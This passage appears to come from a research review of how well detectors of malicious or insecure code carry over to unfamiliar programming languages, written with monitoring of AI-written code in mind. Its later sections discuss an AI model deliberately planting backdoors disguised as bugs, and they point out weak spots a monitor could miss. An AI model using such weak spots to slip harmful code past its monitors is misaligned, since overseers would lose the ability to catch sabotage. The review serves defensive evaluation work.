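| Lamb and colleagues (BewAIre) | – | – | Live | – | Live | – |

Teams that built package detectors usually tested them on live uploads, which gives a realistic false positive rate but leaves recall uncertain. Teams that studied vulnerabilities generally controlled the dates and pairs more carefully, but worked mostly with C and C++.

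Cerebro, MOLOT and *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics* did not measure how often a detector raises false alarms on everyday code in a language it was not trained on, which is the most important gap for a monitor. Cerebro and MOLOT were tested on a held-out language only in the laboratory. The third study reports both error rates for Java and Python, but on small programs written for benchmarks.

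### SemEval-2026 Task 13 as a model for test design

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, has already tested code detectors on unfamiliar programming languages. Its Task 13 in 2026 asked teams to tell AI-written code from human-written code. The task concerns authorship rather than harm, but detectors of malicious code face the same problem with unfamiliar languages.

Khamitov (2026), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains*, describes the main subtask. Teams train on 500,000 samples of Python, C++ and Java, all of them solutions to algorithmic problems. The test adds five languages (Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript) and two kinds of code, from research and from production software. It covers every combination:

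| | Familiar languages | New languages |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithmic problems** | Python, C++, Java | Go, PHP, C#, C, JavaScript |
| **Research and production code** | Python, C++, Java | Go, PHP, C#, C, JavaScript |

This layout lets researchers see whether a detector fails because of the language, the kind of code or both. Few of the studies of harmful code can do this. The organisers also forbid both extra training data and models already fine-tuned for the task, and keep the labels of the 500,000 official test samples hidden. These rules make it harder to tune a detector to the test by accident.

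Khamitov trained several kinds of classifier and measured their macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human-written and AI-written code. His direct classifiers scored above 0.94 on familiar code but only 0.24 to 0.41 on a labelled sample of 1,000 test items. Because 77.7% of that sample was human-written, always answering "human" would have scored 0.44. His best method, which relied on the comments in the code, scored 0.67.

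Differences other than language also contributed to that fall. The labelled sample included new kinds of code and code from new AI models, and only 22% of it was AI-written, compared with 52% of the training data. Python made up 91.5% of the training data, so the detectors had seen little of the other two training languages. The sample's 1,000 items cover eight languages, an average of 125 each, which is too few to estimate each language's error rate precisely.

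A monitor that scores well on familiar code may not have learned to detect harm. If the harmful training samples are human-written malware and the harmless ones come from an AI model, a classifier can score very well by telling human-written code from AI-written code. It would then classify the AI model's harmful code as harmless, even though it was built to catch that code. A test set with the same pairing of author and label would not reveal the fault.

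The competition's other subtasks include code that people and AI models wrote together (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026, *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*). A monitor would encounter such code whenever a model edits an existing project.

### What published tools disclose about languages

Developers can already use several tools to check code from language models. Some of them don't detect harm at all, and the tools' documentation includes little information about how performance varies between programming languages.

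garak is an open-source program for finding weaknesses in language models. Its "malwaregen" detectors use regular expressions, which are fixed text patterns, to check whether a reply contains code. Any code counts as a hit, whether or not it is harmful. This can work if the prompt asked for malware and the model should have refused, but on ordinary programming tasks it would flag every useful answer. The documentation leaves the list of supported languages to the source code.

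Meta's *CodeShield* is closer to an output monitor. It scans code from a language model for insecure patterns, using hand-written rules rather than a learned detector. A quick first scan settles about 90% of cases, and a slower one examines the rest. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeShield as part of a set of safeguards that Meta uses in production. Meta's documentation lists eight supported languages and more than 50 types of weakness, but gives no accuracy for any language. A copy of the package description on Socket, a software security site, lists seven languages.

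CodeShield's rules come from a library called the Insecure Code Detector. In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) list the eight languages it covers: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Rust, Python, Java and PHP. They checked 50 pieces of AI-written code in each language by hand and calculated precision and recall for each language. Overall precision was 96% and overall recall was 79%.

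This is better disclosure than most, but 50 samples per language is very few. The models in the study wrote insecure code about 30% of the time, so a typical language would have had about 15 insecure samples and 35 secure ones. If the detector caught 12 of the 15 insecure samples, its true recall could be between about 52% and 96%. If it raised no false alarms on the 35 secure ones, its true false positive rate could still be above 8%.

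The detector's recall would probably be lower than 79% in general use, because Bhatt and colleagues used the detector itself to build the test. They used it to find insecure code in public projects, then prompted the models to write something similar, so the test concentrates on the kinds of weakness that the detector's rules cover. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found the same effect with other rule-based tools. Their recall was 80% to 94% on tasks that researchers had chosen because such tools flag the solutions, but across the study's benchmarks the tools detected only a small part of the insecure code. The programs they flagged were barely more likely to be insecure than programs chosen at random.

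Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS AI Runtime Enhancements* describes a commercial scanner for malicious code in the output of language models. It supports JavaScript, Python, VBScript, PowerShell, Batch, Shell and Perl. Meta's detector supports eight languages, but the two tools share only JavaScript and Python. The difference makes some sense, since attackers often use scripting languages to run commands, while memory errors are a problem mainly in C and C++. So a list of languages supported for one kind of harm doesn't show which languages are supported for another.

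### From packages and accidental flaws to deliberate harm by an AI model

A monitor of AI-written code would share many of the weaknesses found in other detectors. If it is trained on Python and used on Rust, the syntax changes just as much whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Shortcuts, leaked test data and unrepresentative harmless samples are also problems in both cases. A monitor that fails tests for these problems on ordinary malware is unlikely to do better on subtler harm.

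Good results on package malware apply less well to AI-written code. Much package malware is a small program that steals data as soon as someone installs it. An AI model working on a company's software would change a large, legitimate codebase, and a harmful change might be a few lines among thousands. The 12 legitimate PyPI packages with one added malicious line are a closer match than most of the malware in the archives, and the only detectors tested on them missed all 12.

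Accidental flaws are a closer match when a model plants a backdoor that looks like an ordinary bug. Average recall is informative about accidents, which produce a mixture of flaws, but it can mislead about planted flaws because their author chooses the type. The monitor's worst category may therefore matter more than its average. CodeT5P, for instance, was right about 79% of functions with faulty authentication and 48% of those with memory-buffer errors.

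Another difference is that researchers can estimate the base rate for npm, at about 1 malicious version in 1,000, but have no comparable figure for deliberate harm by AI models. If that rate were 1 program in a million, a monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each correct one. Recall and the false positive rate can be measured on a test set, but precision also depends on the base rate, so a forecast of it for such a monitor is little more than a guess.

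A monitor of AI-written code can often read the user's original request and check whether the code does something that nobody asked for. This makes monitoring easier in one respect than scanning packages, where the scanner has to infer the code's purpose from a description that the attacker may have written. Tests on packages or isolated functions leave out the user's request, so they may underestimate a monitor that uses it.

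Packages come from thousands of people, but a company may use a single AI model for most of its programming. If the monitor misclassifies one of that model's recurring coding patterns, it will repeat the mistake throughout the company's code. A thousand test programs from one model are also less varied than a thousand from different people, so the rule of three would give too tight a bound. When the company switches to a new model, all the code can change at once, and test results from the old model may no longer apply.

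Because real examples are scarce, a test of deliberate harm has to include simulated attacks. Lamb and colleagues combined real attacks with simulated ones written by people and language models, added harmless changes that look risky, and updated the set every week. They also had Datadog's security testers try to deceive the reviewer. This test covers more kinds of harm than an archive of old malware, but simulated attacks can share a style that makes them easier to catch, as may have happened with the synthetic samples in BenchVul. Separate recall figures for real and simulated attacks would show whether the simulated ones were easier to catch, but Datadog's posts don't include them.
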